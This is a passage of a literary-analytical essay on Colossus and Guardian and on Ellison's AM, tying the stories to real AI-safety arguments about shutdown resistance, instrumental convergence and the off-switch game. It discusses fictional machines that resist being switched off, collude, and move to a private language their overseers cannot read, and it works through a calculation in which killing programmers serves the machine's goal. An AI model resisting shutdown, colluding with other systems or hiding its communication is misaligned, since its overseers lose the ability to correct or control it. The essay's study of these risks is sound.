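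Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". The purpose has to be exactly right the first time only because people can't stop the machine and correct a slight error later.

Forbin's team could not interfere with Colossus, so by Wiener's test the outcome depended on the order they gave it. "My purpose was to prevent war," Colossus tells the world, and it says it has done so. The President wanted more than that, since his speech treats peace as only the first step toward ending famine and suffering, and assumes Americans will go on governing themselves. He expected Colossus to prevent war by threatening the Soviet Union. But conquering both countries prevents war better than deterring one of them, because rivals with missiles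 may fight if a threat fails, whereas a single ruler who controls all the missiles has nobody left to fight. The order included none of the President's reasons for preferring deterrence.

It isn't even clear what "war" means in the order. In the film, the machine destroys a Siberian town and sets off warheads in two countries. That would be an act of war if a government did it, but a ruler of the whole world could call it policing. Noessel, in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card*, regrets that Forbin never asks Colossus whether it is now at war with humanity and so breaking its own rule. If its programmers had defined war as fighting between states, Colossus could have answered that it had broken no rule, and Forbin would have learned how narrow the definition was.

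Wiener's account doesn't fit everything in the two works. In the announcement that Kirkus Reviews quotes from the novel, the President makes Colossus responsible for the defense of the nation. If that was the order, Colossus violates it even on a literal reading when it destroys Los Angeles. The film's machine also tells Forbin that it began in man's mind but has "progressed further than that". It may only mean that it has become more intelligent. If it means that it has given itself a new purpose, then even a perfectly worded order would not have saved anyone. That would strengthen the case for keeping a way to stop the machine, since its makers could not rely on careful wording.

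### Why a machine would resist being switched off

Wiener explains why Colossus takes over the world but not why it fights so hard to stay in charge. Two later writers supplied a reason that doesn't require the machine to feel pride, fear or hatred. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. Without being programmed to, it would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while off, and it would try to get more computing power, because that would improve its play.

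Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first claimed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine will not necessarily become kind. His second claim, now called instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. He listed staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

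The film's Colossus does almost all of this. According to Noessel, it improves its own reasoning and hardware, controls people through murder and seizes resources such as weapons. Colossus has the staff build it a voice, takes over the world's television stations and designs a larger successor. Noessel adds that Forbin's team had done nothing to prevent any of it.

An order to prevent war can give Colossus a reason to kill the people trying to switch it off. Suppose it accepts the invented figures from the earlier comparison, a yearly risk of war of 1.2 percent with people in charge and 0.4 percent with an equally reliable machine. Over fifty years, that comes to about 45 percent and 18 percent, so switching Colossus off would add 27 percentage points to the chance of war. If it cares about nothing else, any action that prevents the shutdown is worth taking as long as it adds less than 27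 points to that risk. Shooting a few programmers doesn't start a war, so nothing in this calculation counts against it. Colossus could order the shooting without hating the men or enjoying its power, because its builders gave the men's lives no weight.

The argument has limits that affect how much the stories prove. It applies only to a machine that pursues a goal consistently and understands its own situation, and many machines do neither. The computers that tracked Soviet bombers in the 1960s had no goal in this sense. Being switched off must also interfere with the machine's goal. A machine told to calculate the path of one missile finishes in a second, so turning it off afterward doesn't interfere with its goal. And a machine weaker than its makers has little to gain by open resistance, because they will win.

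Colossus falls outside all of these limits. Its goal, preventing war, is especially dangerous for a machine without an off switch. The job has no end date, so every future year gives the machine another reason to resist shutdown. It also concerns everyone on Earth, so anyone could become an obstacle. And the ceremony that gives Colossus this goal also gives it a nuclear arsenal, which it can use to resist.

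Researchers have since looked for a way to remove a machine's motive for disabling its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, studies a robot that is unsure what people want. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and lets a person who knows if the action is good choose whether to switch it off, it gets 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, an average of 6. So it has a reason to leave the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain it nothing.

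The result depends on the person deciding well. A robot that expects people to press the switch by mistake has less reason to let them. The President argued for Colossus on the grounds that people make mistakes, and a machine that accepted his argument would have reason to keep people away from the switch.

### Would anyone leave out the off switch?

Many viewers have found the premise hard to believe. Anderson writes that the film requires its audience to accept that both governments have given their machines irrevocable control of the missiles. He finds its President "bizarrely complacent" and thinks the film's warning has little effect because its central idea is so implausible. Noessel likes the film more and believes nearly everything in it, including the merger of the machines and the murders, but he can't believe the engineers would make the computer impossible to unplug. He grants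 that it is hard to decide who should be allowed to shut the machine down and when, but he thinks people need a panic button until they are good at making such machines. He finds it just as hard to believe that the scientists and the military, at the height of the Cold War, had failed to consider what might go wrong.

Pynadath answers the first complaint well by comparing Colossus with HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL was built for space exploration, and an astronaut can shut down its higher functions by hand. Colossus came out of a defense program whose sponsors feared other people more than the machine, so they wanted it closed to human interference, by which they presumably meant Soviet interference.

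From the builders' point of view, an off switch is the best target in the country. An enemy who could work it would not need to destroy a thousand missiles, because he could switch off the computer and attack without retaliation. In Jones's novel, Dr. Jack Fisher, one of the chiefs of Forbin's programming office, is a Soviet spy. If that office had held a stop control, Moscow would have had access to it through him.

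The Air Force made a similar choice with real missiles. It fits test missiles with a charge that can destroy them in flight if they go off course. It leaves the charge off missiles that stand ready for war, partly for fear that an enemy might learn the signal and use it. The engineers knew how to build a stop control, but judged that having one was more dangerous than going without.

Still, the builders had options between a single switch and no switch. They could have required five people in five places to act together, so that one spy would not be enough. They could also have made the shutdown take a day, far longer than the half hour of a Soviet attack, so that the Americans would have many hours to notice and cancel a shutdown started by a spy. But a switch with these safeguards would be of little use against Colossus itself, which could threaten any of the five people or fire its missiles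 during the delay. The precautions that protect a switch from an enemy make it slower and more exposed to the machine, and a defense department that feared only the enemy would never notice the problem.

Noessel's second complaint, that everyone is so surprised, holds up better against the film than against the novel. He thinks a few extra lines of dialogue would have fixed it, with the head of the CIA saying they have playbooks for this and Markham replying that Colossus probably memorized them a few seconds after they turned it on. Markham's reply fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning that a machine with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to find the switch first and disable it, or to behave well until nobody is thinking of using it. Colossus does something similar when it lets the technicians finish their work on the warheads. A way back would work only if it included something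 the machine could not reach, such as missiles that need a human crew to fire them. But then Colossus would not have launch authority, and the President would still be responsible for the decision to launch.

In the novel, somebody does see trouble coming. Forbin tells the President of his misgivings before the announcement, and the President dismisses them.

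## How Colossus and Guardian join, and why rivals' machines might side with each other

Forbin's misgivings before the handover were about Colossus alone. Neither he nor the President knew that the Soviet Union was about to switch on Guardian, so nobody on the American side had considered what the two machines might do together.

### The other system

Almost as soon as Colossus goes into service, it finds Guardian. In the film, its message, quoted in Hackaday's *Computers of Fiction Colossus and Guardian* (2024), is "WARN: THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM", followed by coordinates in the Soviet Union. The CIA had seen signs of a large Soviet defense project but did not know what it was.

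*Colossus and the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2001), a post to an internet mailing list, transcribes much of the dialogue that follows. Forbin first suspects a fault, or a joke by one of his programmers. The President checks with the Soviet ambassador and then decides that Forbin must have a spy on his staff. The Secretary of Defense is pleased, because he hadn't expected "bonuses like that". Forbin, who has just told the press that Colossus cannot initiate new thought, admits that he is as surprised as anyone. He runs a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds, but it finishes in 6.45, so the machine is running at least 170 times faster than its builders expected.

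Colossus then wants a line to Guardian. Fehlinger describes this as an order, though TCM's *The Forbin Project* calls it a request. The programmers accuse one another of playing a prank and ignore the order. When nothing happens for half an hour, one of them remarks with relief that they are "still boss". Forbin then persuades the President to provide the line anyway, arguing that they will learn a lot about the Soviet system by setting up exactly what Colossus wants. The President asks what Forbin means by "wants" but approves the line. The Soviets agree too. In the novel, Guardian has asked its own makers for the same thing.

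The Americans expect to use the line to spy on the Soviets, although it could also carry American secrets to Moscow. A better reason for the line would be to prevent war by mistake. In the earlier comparison, the invented figures for a machine that mistakes one false alarm in 200 for an attack were a yearly risk of 0.2 percent for deliberate attack and 1 percent for war by mistake. If Colossus could ask Guardian whether it had launched anything, and this caught nine mistakes in ten, the total risk would fall from 1.2 percent to 0.3 percent. But an attacker would lie, so Colossus would have to be able to inspect Guardian, and a machine open to that kind of inspection has few secrets left.

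Washington and Moscow set up a similar line between their leaders, the hotline, in 1963, because messages between them had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. It was a pair of teleprinter links, not the red telephone usually shown in films. Each leader wrote in his own language and translators worked at the other end, which gave everyone time to think and left a written record. The hotline did not change who could launch weapons, whereas the line between Colossus and Guardian joins the two machines that hold launch authority and runs too fast for anyone to supervise. In Jones's novel the machines later tap the hotline too, so the leaders lose their private channel.

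### From the multiplication table to a private language

Colossus opens with 2 × 1 = 2. Arithmetic is a sensible place to begin because it is the same for both machines, even if they have no vocabulary in common. Suppose one of them sends "2 # 1 @ 2", and the other guesses that @ means "equals". The sign # cannot mean "plus", since two plus one is three, but it could mean "times" or "to the power of". A second message, "2 # 3 @ 6", shows that # means "times", because two to the third power is eight. The sender can then use these signs to define others. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language built up from arithmetic in this way and intended for conversation with beings on other planets.

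The two machines need a method like this because their makers never planned for them to communicate. *Evil AI @ The Movies* points out that their designs also differ, since Colossus is centralized and Guardian, ironically for a Soviet machine, is decentralized.

The lesson reaches calculus in less than an hour. One of the programmers compares the pace to five years at Caltech in fifteen seconds. Dr. Fisher says the material is now beyond the knowledge of any human being. Forbin disagrees, because people can analyze the printout later, and it might become new knowledge for mankind. If the programmer's joke is roughly right, an hour of printout holds 1,200 years of study, and a thousand mathematicians dividing the work perfectly would need more than a year to read it.

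Even that hope disappears when the machines change to what Anderson's *Colossus* calls an "intersystem language", which only they understand. Somebody cleverer might later understand difficult mathematics on paper, but a text in an unknown language is a worse problem. Codebreakers usually start by guessing what some part of a message is about, and here the subject matter is also beyond them.

Before that happens, Forbin's staff find two discoveries in the printout: a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of the astronomer Arthur Eddington's theory of the expanding universe. Forbin tells the President that science seems to be advancing hundreds of years in seconds. Sci-fi Interfaces mildly criticizes the film for having people talk about the machine's intelligence without really demonstrating it, and these lines are most of the evidence for that intelligence.

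The idea behind them was new when Jones wrote. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good had worked during the war with the real Colossus, a British codebreaking machine. Anderson presumes the fictional computer was named in homage to it, but Britain kept the real one secret until the 1970s, so the shared name is more likely a coincidence.

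Fehlinger sees the whole film as a runaway feedback loop of this kind that neither Forbin nor the government planned. This reading fits the start and end better than the middle. Colossus speeds up before it has any contact with Guardian, and since it cannot yet alter its own hardware, Fehlinger infers that it is rewriting its own software. Near the end, Colossus sends out drawings for its successor on Crete, which will take five and a half years to build. The discoveries in between are about gravity and galaxies, and nobody in the film uses them to build a better computer.

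It's also doubtful that Guardian contributed much to the discoveries. The printout records what Colossus is sending, and Forbin tells the head of the CIA that Colossus must be sending Guardian "back to school". Fehlinger concludes that either machine would eventually have outgrown its makers on its own. If he is right, Colossus gained a partner with its own missiles from the link, but little intelligence.

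### The cut and the missiles

The two leaders can no longer tell whether their machines are trading military secrets, and they agree to cut the line. Both designers object, but the leaders overrule them. Kuprin says that cutting the line could be very dangerous, and Forbin can only hope that the machines "aren't too disappointed".

Colossus first looks for a way around the break. RetroZap's *Colossus*, a review of the film, describes screens on which the computer tries one route after another, and compares this to modern internet traffic. Real networks of the day were much more limited. On October 29, 1969, a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first connection over the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network from which the internet grew. It reached a machine at the Stanford Research Institute, which crashed after receiving the first two letters of the word "login".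 Only one line joined the two machines, so there was no other route to try. Programmers at each end had also written the rules the machines used to communicate, whereas Colossus and Guardian work theirs out unaided.

Anderson notes that the film reached theaters a few months after this connection and sees in it the period's anxiety about networks of electronic brains. That anxiety must have existed before the connection, because Jones's novel came out three years earlier and, according to Fehlinger, Universal held the finished film back for a year.

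When rerouting fails, both machines demand the line back. Colossus threatens to fire at a Soviet oil field, which the scientists take for a bluff, and launches while the President is still reprimanding it. Guardian launches at an air force base in Texas. The leaders wait slightly too long to reconnect the machines. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys the oil complex at Sayan-Sibirsk and the town around it. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Russians said they had been trying to reconnect Guardian and ran out of time, so people died because of an unreasonable deadline. The missiles' flight time set that deadline, so nobody could extend it after launch.

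Both governments lie about what happened. The Americans announce that a missile strayed off course during a test and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

The novel and the film handle the crisis differently.

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the link | Each machine asks its own makers | Colossus |
| Target of the American missile | The Soviet Union | Oil complex in Siberia |
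| Target of the Soviet missile | Texas | Air force base in Texas |
| American missile | Intercepted after the leaders give in | Hits the oil complex and the town |
| Soviet missile | Intercepted after the leaders give in | Intercepted by Colossus |
| Deaths | Thousands, from the explosions when the machines destroy the missiles | People at the oil complex and in the town |

In the novel, the President's private aide, Prytzkammer, also dies of fright while the threat lasts. Jones's machines destroy both missiles as agreed, but thousands of people still die. In Bridges's screenplay, one missile gets through, which makes the consequences of delay clearer, and all the deaths are in the Soviet Union.

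The real hotline's cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A Danish bulldozer operator once cut it by accident, and a Finnish farmer once plowed it up. Engineers repaired it and nothing else happened, since the governments could still communicate by radio and through their ambassadors. A machine prepared to launch a missile in response to a cut would need to be very good at distinguishing deliberate cuts from accidents.

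### Why neither government could hold out

Guardian has launched a missile at Texas, and Colossus has launched one at Siberia. Only the target country's own machine could shoot each missile down, and both machines are withholding that protection.

That rules out all of a president's usual responses. He cannot intercept the missile or threaten to retaliate, because Colossus controls both the defenses and the country's own missiles. A threat would also be useless because the Soviet leader did not order the attack and cannot call it off. Retaliation would kill people who are in the same trouble as the Americans. The president cannot even surrender by himself, because the Soviets must also reconnect their end of the line.

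Deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose. If the American government destroyed a Siberian town, it would expect to lose an American one, and then perhaps everything. Colossus and Guardian sit in protected sites and can trade a missile each without much damage to anything they need. The exchange doesn't grow into a war because the machines decide whether to fire again, and they want the same thing.

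To use invented numbers, suppose the Soviet missile would kill 50,000 people and the President thinks restoring the line, with the secrets and control he would lose, is as bad as 10,000 deaths. He should refuse if he puts the chance of being hit below 20 percent, because the expected deaths from refusing are then below 10,000. If he thinks the chance is higher, he should give in.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Chance of a hit if he refuses | Expected deaths | Decision |
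|---|---|---|---|
| A threat he takes for a bluff | 5% | 2,500 | Refuse |
| Missile in flight, Colossus controls the defenses | 95% | 47,500 | Give in |
| Missile in flight, his own officers can stop nine in ten | 9.5% | 4,750 | Refuse |

The president in the film could have held out, even with a missile already on its way, if humans had commanded interceptors that worked about four times in five. The real United States had no working antimissile system in 1970, so a real president would have been no better off.

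The President may also have underestimated the harm of giving in. He thinks he is conceding only a communications line, but it is the first of a series of demands that ends with the machine ruling the world. Had he foreseen this and counted it as equal to 100,000 deaths, he would have refused and lost the air base and the people around it. Colossus and Guardian could then have aimed at a city of a million people, where even an 11 percent chance of a hit would mean 110,000 expected deaths, enough to make him give in one round later. The machines also need to carry out their threat only once. When they later want Kuprin dead, they only have to threaten Moscow.

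Colossus could perhaps have managed this alone, since by the end of the film it is willing to set off a warhead in an American silo. But when the two machines act together, each fires only at the country it was built to fire at, and fails its own country only by not defending it until the line is restored. If their makers had given them a firm rule against attacking their own side, neither would have had to break it.

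### Two allies, one machine, or a conquest

The machines launch while the line between them is down, so they cannot be coordinating as they act. They may have agreed beforehand what to do if anyone cut them off, or they may have arrived at the same plan separately. Schelling had shown in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York with no place arranged, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Fehlinger instead calls Guardian's missile retaliation in kind, which would mean Guardian was only doing its job. That explains the launch, but in the novel both machines refuse to shoot down the missiles until the leaders give in, whereas a loyal Soviet deterrent would have protected Soviet territory at once.

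At this stage, the evidence favors cooperation between two agents whose goals are compatible. How compatible the machines' goals are depends on their orders. "Keep America safe" and "keep the Soviet Union safe" conflict whenever one country can gain at the other's expense. Two machines ordered to prevent war have compatible goals, because a war between their countries would mean that both had failed. Colossus says that its purpose was to prevent war, and if Guardian's makers gave it the same purpose, the machines had no reason to fight. Each was the other's greatest danger while they were strangers. The link removed that danger, and the governments brought it back by cutting the line. A machine whose only goal was to prevent war could reasonably have decided that the other machine was its ally and its own government was the obstacle.

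Guardian's conduct after Sayan-Sibirsk fits this. An American missile has destroyed a Soviet town and no Soviet missile has hit America, yet Guardian does not retaliate. By then, it is not protecting the Soviet Union's standing against the United States.

Later in the film, Colossus announces that it and Guardian have become one. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, the joined machine calls itself Unity, and Fehlinger compares the two machines to the paired hemispheres of a brain. A full merger would leave one set of goals and one memory, with no second machine to bargain with or deceive. The announcement and the single voice that follows support this reading, but the film never explains how two machines of different design could merge.

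Distance is one difficulty with treating the joined machines as a single agent. If Guardian is near Moscow, it is nearly 9,000 kilometers from the Rockies, and a signal traveling at the speed of light takes about 0.03 seconds to get there. A Control Data 6600, a leading computer of the 1960s, could carry out about 90,000 instructions in that time, and Colossus is far faster. Each half would have to do a great deal of thinking before it heard from the other. They might still count as one agent if they always wanted the same things, but from outside it would be hard to tell such an agent from two very close allies.

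The remaining possibility is that Colossus took Guardian over. Anderson goes further, wrongly writing that Colossus destroys the Soviet machine soon after the two merge their data. Colossus hits only two Soviet targets, the oil complex with its town and, much later, a missile silo. Guardian is still working after the link is restored, because both machines order Forbin home from Rome, and the announcement describes a fusion.

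The mistake has some basis, however. The joined machine gives itself new names, but it still uses the Colossus logo when it addresses the world as World Control, and Forbin still calls it Colossus. It speaks of countries not yet under "Colossus control". Guardian stops appearing as a separate character. Fehlinger finds some support in the film for the idea that Guardian was the more primitive system and needed Colossus's teaching to catch up. If so, Colossus might have passed on its own goals along with the calculus, and nobody could have noticed, because by then no human could read the lessons. But in Jones's novel, Guardian itself asks for the link before Colossus has taught it anything.

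The film moves from the first of these arrangements to the second. While Colossus and Guardian were two agents, the governments could have tried to turn one against the other, perhaps by persuading Guardian that Colossus was cheating. Nobody in the film attempts this, and once the machines have fused it is no longer possible. If Colossus did take Guardian over, then an American machine has conquered the Soviet Union, but the United States gains nothing because it has been defeated too.

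## Ellison's AM: a war machine that keeps its makers' purpose

Jones and Bridges take several scenes to join Colossus and Guardian, while Ellison joins his three computers with the words "he linked himself", spoken by a tired man telling a bedtime story.

Gorrister, one of the five captives, tells the story. In the text that IF (1967) printed, AM has just blinded another captive, Benny, for trying to climb out, and the others tell stories around a fire to stop him crying. Benny likes to hear where AM came from. Gorrister has told him a thousand times, and Benny beats the floor with his fist if Gorrister doesn't start at the beginning.

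In his account, the third world war became "a very complex war", and the powers sank shafts and built a Chinese AM, a Russian AM and a "Yankee AM" to handle it. Everything was fine until they had added so many parts that the machines honeycombed the whole planet. One day AM woke up, knew who he was and linked himself. Then, without sending any government an ultimatum, he began "feeding all the killing data" until only five people were left.

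Gorrister also explains the name. AM first stood for Allied Mastercomputer and then for Adaptive Manipulator. After the machine became conscious and linked itself up, people called it an Aggressive Menace, but by then it was too late. Finally the machine gave the two letters its own meaning, from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". "Adaptive" is the only hint of how a war machine could have turned into something else. Ower (1974), in *Manacle-Forged Minds*, also hears in the name a pun on "man" and an echo of the Book of Exodus, where God names himself to Moses as "I am that I am".

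### Whether the American machine absorbed the others

Gorrister says only that "AM" woke. He lists the American machine last and gives it no special part, though many summaries of the story say that it woke first and absorbed the other two. Ower takes him to mean that all three networks became conscious and then merged. Ellison's wording also allows that the three were already so entangled that a single mind woke up in all of them. Gorrister talks of "building AM" as if there had only ever been one.

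Gorrister's story is the only evidence of what happened between the machines, and in it no country's machine won. He is a weak witness, though. He was a peace marcher and a conscientious objector, he tries to make the story shorter each time, and Ellison doesn't explain how he knows what happened inside the machines. It is also odd that three powers at war with one another all gave their computers the same English name.

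The idea that one machine absorbed the others probably comes from the 1995 computer game, in which the American machine takes over the rest. Some summaries of the story repeat another of the game's inventions, that AM uses research by one of its captives to prolong their lives.

### The Russian and Chinese computers in the game

Ellison wrote the game's 130-page treatment with David Sears, a magazine writer who had never worked on a game. Sears asked him why AM had saved these five people. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* calls this the game's central question. They answered it by giving each captive a weakness or a guilty past. The story reveals almost nothing about Nimdok, but in the game he is a Nazi doctor whose research keeps the captives alive. AM builds an ordeal around each captive's failings, and the player does best by making the captive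 behave decently.

In the game, the merger is incomplete, and the Russian and Chinese computers survive inside AM as separate minds that resent it. They appear as guides in the ordeals and help to turn one captive into a program that can enter AM's mind and shut down its parts. The designers modeled these parts on Freud's id, ego and superego. The player also learns that 750 people are asleep on the Moon, where AM has not noticed them.

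The game's players can therefore turn the joined computers against each other, which nobody tries with Guardian, but they gain little by it. In one ending, the captive defeats AM, and the Russian and Chinese computers take its place. They let AM choose what happens to the last human, and it turns him or her into the same kind of mouthless blob that Ted becomes in the story. In another, AM joins with them again and wakes up. Five of the seven endings finish with the human turned into a blob, and in a sixth, the sleepers on the Moon die. Humanity recovers only if the player shuts down all three computers.

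Ellison had promised a game nobody could win. Sears says he talked Ellison out of having only bad endings, though in 2013 Ellison still insisted that players "could not actually beat it". The game isn't evidence of what Ellison meant in 1967. In the story AM has one voice, and the Russian and Chinese machines never appear again.

### Why AM hates people

AM states its feelings once, when it enters Ted's unconscious mind and shows him a steel pillar with neon lettering. AM has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, more than four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It declares that if the word "hate" were engraved on every nanoangstrom of them, all those words would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans at that instant. A nanoangstrom is at most a billionth of the width of an atom, so the word would appear about 6 × 10³⁰ times.

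The message on the pillar includes no reason for AM's hatred, so Ted supplies one. He says people made AM conscious by accident and left it with nothing to do with its thoughts: "He could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong." In its rage, AM killed nearly everyone, found that it was still trapped, and kept five people to punish forever.

Ellison said much the same in a 2013 interview. He described AM as having great powers but being only plates, steel and gauges, unable to go anywhere, like "the unloved child of a family that doesn't pay it any attention". He also called the story a warning about "the misuse of technology", especially by the military. These are different explanations of AM's hatred. If AM hates because it is a mind shut up in a machine, a conscious weather computer might have done the same, whereas the fault lies with the war if AM hates because of what people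 built it for.

The literary scholar Darren Harris-Fain prefers the second. His *Created in the Image of God* (1991) traces AM's cruelty to the hatred and madness of the people who programmed it for war. He quotes Ellison on another project: "The only thing that can make machines hurt us is ourselves." He also points to a 1960 novel in which Ellison invented a similar supercomputer for tasks too complex for people. It stays benevolent because it obeys Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Ellison evidently didn't think a vast computer was bound to turn on its makers.

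The war could explain more than Harris-Fain claims. If each machine held plans for destroying the other two countries, a joined machine that carried out everything in its memory would attack America, Russia and China twice each, without hating anybody. That fits Gorrister's phrase about the killing data, which AM did not have to invent because the three countries' general staffs had already supplied it.

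This reading has gaps. Each machine presumably also had orders to protect its own side, plans for a war among three powers would have spared some neutral countries, and no war plan would call for 109 years of torture. But Ted says the torture keeps AM "reminded, amused, proficient at hating man". Armies stay proficient between wars by training, and AM has kept five people to practice on because it has no other enemies left.

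Ted's own explanation, that AM can't do anything with its mind, is also weak, because AM makes a blistering artificial sun, rebuilds human bodies and creates a bird with a head the size of a Tudor mansion. It could surely build itself something to wander in. Ower gives a better account of what AM lacks. He sees AM as the kind of mind Descartes described, which can observe and manipulate the world but never belong to it. People escape their own minds through sex, imagination and finally death, and Ower thinks all three depend on having a living body. He therefore takes AM's contempt for its soft captives to be envy, above all of their ability to die. This would explain why AM's tortures so often involve food, sex and flesh, and why it is so furious when four of its captives escape by dying.

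### The talkfields

Later editions break up the story with strips of punched tape, which Ellison called talkfields. The version in IF doesn't have them. The strips use the standard teleprinter code of the time, in which each character is a row of up to five holes. An A has holes in the first two positions and an M in the last three. One tape spells out "I think, therefore I am" and the other has the same sentence in Latin.

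For years publishers printed the tapes garbled, upside down or in mirror image. Flipping the order of the holes turns an A into an O and an M into a U, so even a reader who knew the code would have found nonsense. Harris-Fain credits the 1987 collection *The Essential Ellison* with finally printing them correctly.

The talkfields, AM's coded tapes, are its only words that don't reach the reader through Ted. They contain no hatred and only repeat that AM exists. Joann Cobb argued in 1983 that readers can't decipher the tapes and so depend on Ted to interpret the machine for them. That is true of most readers, but anyone with a table of the code can read them.

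### The killings in the ice cave

AM has stopped its captives from killing themselves before. But Ted has noticed that they are immortal yet "not indestructible", and he hopes they might one day "sneak a death past him". AM's cruelty gives him the chance. Benny starts eating Gorrister's face because the group can't open its canned food. Ted is sure AM will let Benny continue, since it can keep Gorrister alive afterward. Gorrister's screams bring down the icicles that Ted and Ellen use as spears.

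Ted thinks they have "only a heartbeat" before AM intervenes. He doesn't discuss the plan with anyone, and Ellen works it out by watching him. Forbin's plots against Colossus took days or years and involved many people, which gave the machine time to find them. AM can enter Ted's mind, but this plot gives it hardly anything to find until the first two men are dead.

The killings show the limits of AM's power. It can keep a starving body alive for months, and after an earthquake it returns Ellen and Nimdok "hideously mangled" and they walk on, Ellen with a limp. But it can't bring back the dead, and it apparently can't make new people either. Harris-Fain observes that Ellen has had no children in 109 years, although AM would presumably like more victims. So when four of the last five humans die within a few seconds, AM has no way to replace them.

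AM then prevents Ted from using the same method on himself. It gives him a body that can't run into a wall, hold its breath or cut its throat, and it slows his sense of time until a single word takes him ten months. Ted is a little happier knowing that the other four are safe, but he concedes that AM has won.

### God, devil and double

AM enjoys playing the God of Exodus. It sends the captives manna that tastes of boiled boar urine, speaks to them from a burning bush, and has angels drop Ellen and Nimdok from the air while a choir sings "Go Down Moses". Charles Brady based his 1976 article, *The Computer as a Symbol of God*, on these parallels. According to Harris-Fain, Brady thought the story was not blasphemous because Ellison's target was "God-the-puppet-master", a false idol. Harris-Fain thinks Ellison did mean to blaspheme, because Ellison said in interviews that there is no God and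 that people should put their faith in one another.

Ower reads AM as the reverse of God. God needs nothing outside himself and is happy alone, whereas AM is alone and in torment, which is closer to the condition of Satan. AM also has a chosen people, its five captives, but it chose them as objects of its hatred. This reading seems truer to the story than treating AM simply as a symbol of God. AM stages the burning bush and the angels but can't perform a real miracle at the end, when one would help it, and Ted says of AM that "he was not God".

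Other critics have focused on how much AM resembles Ted. Joseph Francavilla, whom Harris-Fain quotes, saw the two as halves of human nature. AM is the dark half, and Ted is the half represented by Prometheus, who stole fire for mankind and suffered endlessly for it. Francavilla returned to the story in a 1994 article on the divided self in Ellison's fiction, which treated the captives' altered selves as mirrors of AM's condition. The ending fits this reading. Ted complained that people had allowed AM to think but to do nothing with its thoughts, and AM leaves him in the same state, with his mind intact in a body that can do nothing. Ower notes that the story's title describes AM as well as Ted.

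Harris-Fain also finds the likeness in the wording. Ted's brain and AM's circuits both "chitter", and the pit that AM finds in Ted's mind recalls the shafts that its builders sank into the Earth. But he thinks Ted is better than AM. By killing the others, Ted gives up his own chance of escape for their sake, which AM could never do. That is why Ellison could call such a grim work "a positive, humanistic, upbeat story".

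George Slusser, who wrote a book on Ellison in 1977, was less sure. He thought that Ted becomes one with AM when he decides that the others must die, and that his motive could be "misguided love or disguised hate". The text gives this reading some support, since Ted asks nobody's permission and can only hope that the look on Ellen's face meant thank you. But Ellen killed Nimdok herself, so at least one other captive seems to have thought that death was the way out.

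### How far to believe Ted

Ted narrates the whole story and insists that he is the only one "still sane and whole" and that AM has never tampered with his mind. He says this while hiding in the dark, after fleeing from a smell and deciding that the other four hate him. Diane Andrews Henningfeld (2002), in an essay for students, compares him to Edgar Allan Poe's mad narrators. She argues that he can't be a Christlike hero if he is insane, because the killings may then be only an act of paranoia. She also asks whether the other survivors exist at all, since nothing outside Ted's mind confirms that they do.

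Her first point is good. The second leaves nothing in the story to discuss, and asking which of Ted's statements have some support is more useful. The account of AM's origin comes from Gorrister, who tells it aloud to people who lived through the same war, and none of them corrects him. The limit on AM's power also has decent support, because Ted reports that the four have stayed dead for what he thinks is hundreds of years, despite whatever AM did in its fury.

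Ted's account of AM's motive has the least support. Early on, he says none of the captives knows why AM saved them or torments them. He learns the answer later, while unconscious, from AM itself, which constantly deceives him. He then says AM feels the "innate loathing" that all machines have always felt for their makers. Harris-Fain replies that it is hard to imagine a toaster or a refrigerator with such malice, and suspects that Ted is describing his own hatred of people. He doesn't think Ted made up AM's hatred entirely, though, and 109 years of torture are hard to explain without it.

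In the IF printing, Ted says that Ellen had "five men all to herself", though there are only four. Harris-Fain once planned to argue that AM was the fifth man, but he dropped the idea after finding that other printings said four and asking Ellison about it.

### AM and Colossus

| | Colossus | AM |
|---|---|---|
| What its makers wanted | To prevent a war | To manage a war already under way |
| Why it uses force | To make people obey | To kill them, and later to hurt them |
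| Survivors | Nearly everyone, under its rule | Five people, kept for torture |
| The makers' best chance to avoid disaster | Before they sealed the machine | Before the machines spread through the planet |

Colossus kills people to get what it wants, which is a world without war. Such a world can still have billions of people in it, so anyone who obeys can expect to live. AM offers its captives no terms. It wants only their suffering, so they can't save themselves by surrendering, and they can thwart it only by dying.

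The difference in purpose also makes AM's origin harder to explain. Colossus and Guardian can both carry out their orders, but three machines ordered to defeat one another can't all succeed. Something other than their orders must have brought Ellison's computers together, and his only explanation is that AM woke up. Perhaps they discovered a shared grievance against the people who built them, but nobody in the story says so.

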